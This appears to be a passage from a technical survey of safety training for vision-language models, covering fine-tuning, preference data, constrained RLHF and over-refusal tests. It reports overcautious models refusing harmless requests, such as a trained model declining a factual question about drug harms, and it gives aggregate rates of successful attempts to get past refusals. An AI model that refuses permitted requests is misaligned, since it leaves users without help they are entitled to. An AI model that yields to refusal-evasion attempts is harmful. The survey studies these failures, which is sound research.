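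The most important experiment on inherited refusals used text-only safety data instead of VLGuard. The resulting model answered none of the plainly harmful written requests, but it still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about harmless pictures, barely fewer than before, even though the harm in those requests is in the words. A developer who relies on the language model's earlier safety training is therefore taking a considerable risk.

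VLGuard's test questions come from the same process as its training examples, so the near-zero rates on them probably overstate how well the repair works. But the repair shows that SFT can restore refusals as well as weaken them.

### Harmlessness preferences

Preference pairs can capture finer distinctions than the refusals in SFT examples, such as that a useful warning is better than a bare refusal. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 100,788 preference pairs covering 53 kinds of harm.

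The team collected images from the web and used Google's Gemini models to write three prompts for each: a simple question, a harder question and a statement. Twelve models answered the prompts, including one that the team had deliberately pushed into answering badly. GPT-4V then compared two answers at a time and picked the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if both were equally harmless. The team ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded pairs that produced inconsistent choices or a tie.

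The labels are far from perfect. A safety classifier judged 11.7% of the chosen answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. In some pairs both answers are presumably harmful, so the model learns to prefer the milder one.

Training on the preference pairs nevertheless cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 44.2% of 265 test questions to none, with either DPO or PPO. DPO needed less data. With about 5,000 pairs, it cut the unsafe rate to 1.9%, while PPO's rate was still 10.2%. With about 90,000 pairs, PPO produced the more helpful model. Its answers beat GPT-4V's in 71% of the comparisons where both answers were safe, compared with 51% for DPO. GPT-4V judged these comparisons, but any bias towards its own answers would have lowered the trained models' scores.

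The range of models supplying the answers also affected safety. When LLaVA was trained on 10,000 pairs from only the three safest models, 65% of attempts to get past its refusals still succeeded. The rate was 61% with pairs from the five least safe models and 6.5% with pairs from all twelve. This fits the idea that a preference pair is most useful for training when its two answers really differ in safety.

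Zhang and colleagues write that general ability did not decline significantly, but their own table shows that truthfulness fell. The score on POPE, a set of simple questions about what is in a picture, dropped from 85.9 to 78.6 after DPO on 30,000 pairs and to 82.8 after PPO. The seven-point drop after DPO isn't small. Training a model to be safe can evidently make it less truthful about images.

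One of the paper's examples of success also looks doubtful. A user asks which illegal drugs are most likely to cause lasting physical and psychological harm. The original LLaVA names heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and warns of addiction and organ damage, roughly as a health leaflet would. The DPO version declines to answer. If refusals like this are labeled as improvements in the training data, a low unsafe rate partly reflects a very broad definition of harm.

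### Helpfulness under a safety limit

SPA-VL combines harmlessness and helpfulness in a single judgement. In earlier work on text models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Safe RLHF* that annotators find the tension between the two confusing, and that developers should collect the judgements separately. Ji and colleagues extended this approach to images in *Safe RLHF-V*. For each pair of answers, their dataset records which is more helpful and, independently, which is safer. GPT-4o appears to have supplied these labels, despite the "human feedback" in the method's name. On the safety scale, which runs from −3 to 3, a bare refusal scores only 0 or 1, and the top scores are reserved for answers that warn and advise.

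The team trains two models on these labels. The reward model scores helpfulness in the usual way. The cost model scores harm, and its loss has an extra term that pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. A safety limit requires this fixed zero point, which the ordinary pairwise loss doesn't provide. Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, though the cost model reached 80.4% with 30,000.

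The vision-language model should then earn the highest possible reward while its cost stays at or below zero. Training turns this into a contest between the model's parameters $\theta$ and a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward of the model's answers and $J_C$ their average cost. The multiplier sets the price of harm, and it changes during training:

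$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda - \alpha\,(b - J_C(\theta))\big]$$

where $b$ is the permitted average cost, $\alpha$ the step size and $\nu_{\max}$ an upper limit on $\lambda$. With $b$ at 0 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, an average cost of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.05, and an average cost of −0.5 lowers it by the same amount.

In the chained boat example, suppose instructions for removing the lock have a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, while advice to contact the harbour office with proof of ownership has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of −1. When $\lambda$ is 0, only helpfulness counts, so the instructions score higher. When $\lambda$ is 2, the instructions score 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the advice scores 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. A bare refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −1 would score 1, so training still favours the useful advice over refusing.

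In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose quickly to its upper limit early in training, when the model was often unsafe. It then rose and fell with the cost, and dropped towards zero as the model learned to stay within the cost limit. Without the upper limit on $\lambda$, training could collapse. When Ji and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ in advance, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values made the model produce gibberish.

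The paper states the safety limit for every answer, but the training update uses the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Those harmful answers may matter most in a chatbot that many people use.

Ji and colleagues compared several training methods on the same dataset. GPT-4o chose between each trained model's answers and the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on their own test, DPO on the helpfulness labels alone lowered the safety win rate to 23.5%, which is good evidence that preference training for helpfulness can make a model less safe. Training on the safety labels alone raised it to 79.3% with DPO and 95.7% with PPO. Safe RLHF-V reached only 57.9% for safety but 77.0% for helpfulness.

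The constraint therefore improved helpfulness but lost much of the available safety gain. It is hard to tell whether this tradeoff was worthwhile, because win rates don't measure how many harmful answers remain. The reported 34.2% improvement in safety doesn't mean 34.2% fewer harmful answers. Safety-only training didn't always reduce helpfulness. On another benchmark, LLaVA-1.6-7B had a helpfulness win rate of 55.4% after PPO on the safety labels, compared with 70.4% after Safe RLHF-V.

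### Safety as part of general preference training

MM-RLHF covers many subjects, including safety. The table shows how often LLaVA-OneVision-7B failed Zhang and colleagues' safety tests before and after training with MM-DPO.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless images (558) | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmful images (442) | 80.1% | 24.2% |
| Attempts to get around refusals (100) | 41.2% | 8.3% |
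| Attempts to get around refusals (600) | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Attempts to get around refusals (18) | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Images altered to mislead the model (100) | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 40.2% | 13.9% |

The average fell by about two thirds, but the first two tests account for two thirds of that improvement. Both came from VLGuard, as did much of the safety training data. Without them, the average would have fallen from 25.2% to 12.1%. That is still a large gain, and it is better evidence than the full average that the training works on unfamiliar requests. The full average also gives a set of 18 questions the same weight as a set of 600.

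The result for altered images is disappointing because the training data included 500 such images. The test checks whether the model's description mentions things the alteration was meant to make it see, so it measures accuracy under attack more than harmful behavior. A change of three images in 100 could easily be due to chance.

Smaller models gained less. The average fell from 65.4% to 47.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and from 46.6% to 38.9% for InternVL-1B.

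In a separate 500-question test of identifying dangerous objects and assessing their risk, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score fell from 82% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the decline. Perhaps the model had begun to avoid dangerous subjects, although the two smaller models improved on this test. Recognising danger is a different ability from refusing to help with something dangerous, and someone who asks whether a bottle under the sink is poisonous needs a model that can recognise danger. None of the safety tests measured over-refusal, so part of the improvement in safety could have come from models refusing more often.

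### Supervised or preference-based training?

None of these studies compares SFT with preference-based training on the same model and the same safety data. Neither the SPA-VL paper nor the comparison by Ji and colleagues includes an SFT baseline.

The closest to a direct comparison of SFT and preference training comes from VLGuard's test questions, which both Zong and colleagues and the MM-RLHF team used. After SFT, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered under 1% of the harmful requests in either half of the test. After preference training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B still failed on 10.6% of one half and 24.2% of the other. SFT seems to have worked better, and with fewer resources. But the models differ, and safety examples made up over a third of the SFT data and only about 7% of MM-RLHF's questions. VLGuard's examples also teach the explicit refusals needed to pass its test. A model that learned from ranked answers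 to give a tactful warning might fail that test even if its responses were harmless.

SFT therefore looks sufficient for teaching a model to refuse. The stronger argument for preference training is that it may improve the quality of the model's responses to requests it should refuse, which a refusal rate can't measure.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) doubt that models fine-tuned on VLGuard have learned much about harm. Harmful and harmless questions in VLGuard tend to use different wording, so a model can learn to refuse certain phrasings regardless of what the user wants. To test this, the team made small wording changes that were not meant to alter the substance of the requests. The table shows the results on VLGuard for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

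| Training | Harmful compliance, original wording | Harmful compliance, new wording | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| SFT on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The most damning result is the over-refusal. The fine-tuned model answered almost all of the harmless questions as written but refused over 90% of them after a trivial change in wording. Blurring the pictures or adding noise to them hardly affected any of the results, which also suggests that the model was deciding whether to refuse based on the words.

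The compliance figures are less reliable. The team tried three new wordings of each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. With one attempt, the rate was about 25%. The judge also checked only whether an answer was relevant to the request, not whether it was harmful, so a relevant warning could count as compliance. Still, a rise from 0.2% to 25% is too large for the judge alone to explain.

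The problem also occurred with preference training. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the SPA-VL model trained with PPO. Harmful compliance rose from about 12% to nearly 30% after one change of wording and to over 60% after repeated attempts. Over-refusal rose from 39% to 79%. Reward models trained on hallucination data also learned shortcuts in the text, so a similar effect from safety data is unsurprising.

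The team's remedy is unlearning, which tries to remove harmful material from the model instead of teaching it to refuse. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the harmful material relative to the reference model, as DPO does with rejected answers, but has no chosen answer to make more likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs towards a random direction. Both methods also train on harmless examples to preserve the model's other abilities, and accuracy on general questions fell by about a point.

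Both methods were much more robust than SFT to changes in wording. However, the RMU model explicitly refused only 4.8% of the harmful requests and gave irrelevant responses to 94%. These responses are safe in a narrow sense, but a person who doesn't realise that they are asking about something dangerous gets neither an answer nor a warning.

Better data might be a simpler remedy. If the same words appeared equally often in harmful and harmless questions, or the same question came with both a harmful and a harmless picture, the model could no longer infer the answer from the wording alone. Paired plots with different answers had this effect in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues didn't test the idea for safety.

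### Refusing harmless requests

Training on too much safety data, or on the wrong mixture of data, can make a model refuse harmless requests. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, and text-only examples worked as well as examples with images.

A fine-tuning recipe that works on one model can fail on another. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that InternVL2-8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful after fine-tuning on VLGuard and 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data. LLaVA stayed helpful, which the paper attributes to those examples coming from its own training data.

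Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. Two SFT models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B refused under 5% of VLGuard's harmless questions but 60% and 69% of SPA-VL's. The SPA-VL model trained with PPO refused about 39% of the SPA-VL questions. Its lower rate could come from its data rather than from preference training, because it had trained on questions from the same source. LLaVA refused 15% of these questions before any safety training, so some of them may not be entirely harmless.

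*MOSSBench* (2024) tests over-refusal with 300 harmless requests whose pictures or wording look dangerous. Some of the 20 models tested refused as many as 76% of them, and models that were safer on harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. This suggests that many models have become stricter without getting much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But the requests were chosen to be confusing, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use.

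Preference pairs offer a way to correct needless refusals, which can be used as the rejected answers. SPA-VL does this to some extent by marking the more helpful of two equally harmless answers as preferred. The effect seems to require a lot of data. When shown a picture of a dog that had eaten some pretzels and asked what should be done, the DPO model trained on 30,000 pairs began by apologising that it couldn't give advice, while the one trained on 90,000 pairs described the picture and discussed whether pretzels are bad for dogs.

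A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Ji and colleagues trained a separate guard model to check each answer and have the original model regenerate any that look harmful. Five rounds of this improved safety by an average of 40.9%. The guard wrongly flagged 20% of the safe answers in their test, compared with 71% for an existing open guard model, so filtering still leads to over-refusal, now caused by the guard.

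### Safety after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards correct solutions to problems such as those in geometry, but the reward does not measure harm. If fine-tuning on harmless image data can weaken refusals, long training on mathematics might do the same. *Think in Safety* (2025) evaluated eleven multimodal reasoning models on five safety benchmarks and found that most had become less safe. The losses were large on tests that try to get around refusals and smaller on tests of whether a model notices danger in a situation. Long reasoning improved safety on some tests of the second kind.

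That mixed result makes sense because reasoning can help a model work out that a lock in a photograph probably belongs to somebody else, but it also gives the model more opportunities to justify answering. The paper's remedy, SFT on examples whose reasoning considers safety before the answer, improved results on both kinds of test. As with the studies of reasoning and hallucination, comparing finished models can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

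Safety can also be part of the reward. *SafeGRPO* (2025) has the model label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe while it reasons, and rules compare those labels with known ones. This makes part of safety checkable, and the separate label for the combination addresses cases where the image and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. However, a model may label a request correctly and still write a poor reply, which this check would miss.

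### What developers report

Because open developers say little about image safety, system cards for closed models are the main source of results. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4V reported that, after training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in an internal test, and all requests to guess things about people that a photograph can't show. The 2025 card for GPT-5 reports that the model scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tests that combine text and an image to make a disallowed request. That score is the share of outputs that are not unsafe, so a refusal counts as much as a safe and useful answer.

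Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, reports safety on image inputs only as a change from the previous model, so the actual rate of harmful answers is unknown. It lists unjustified refusals separately. These companies use their own private test questions, so their numbers can't be compared with one another or with the research results. The numbers also describe finished products, often with added filters, so they don't show the effect of preference training alone.
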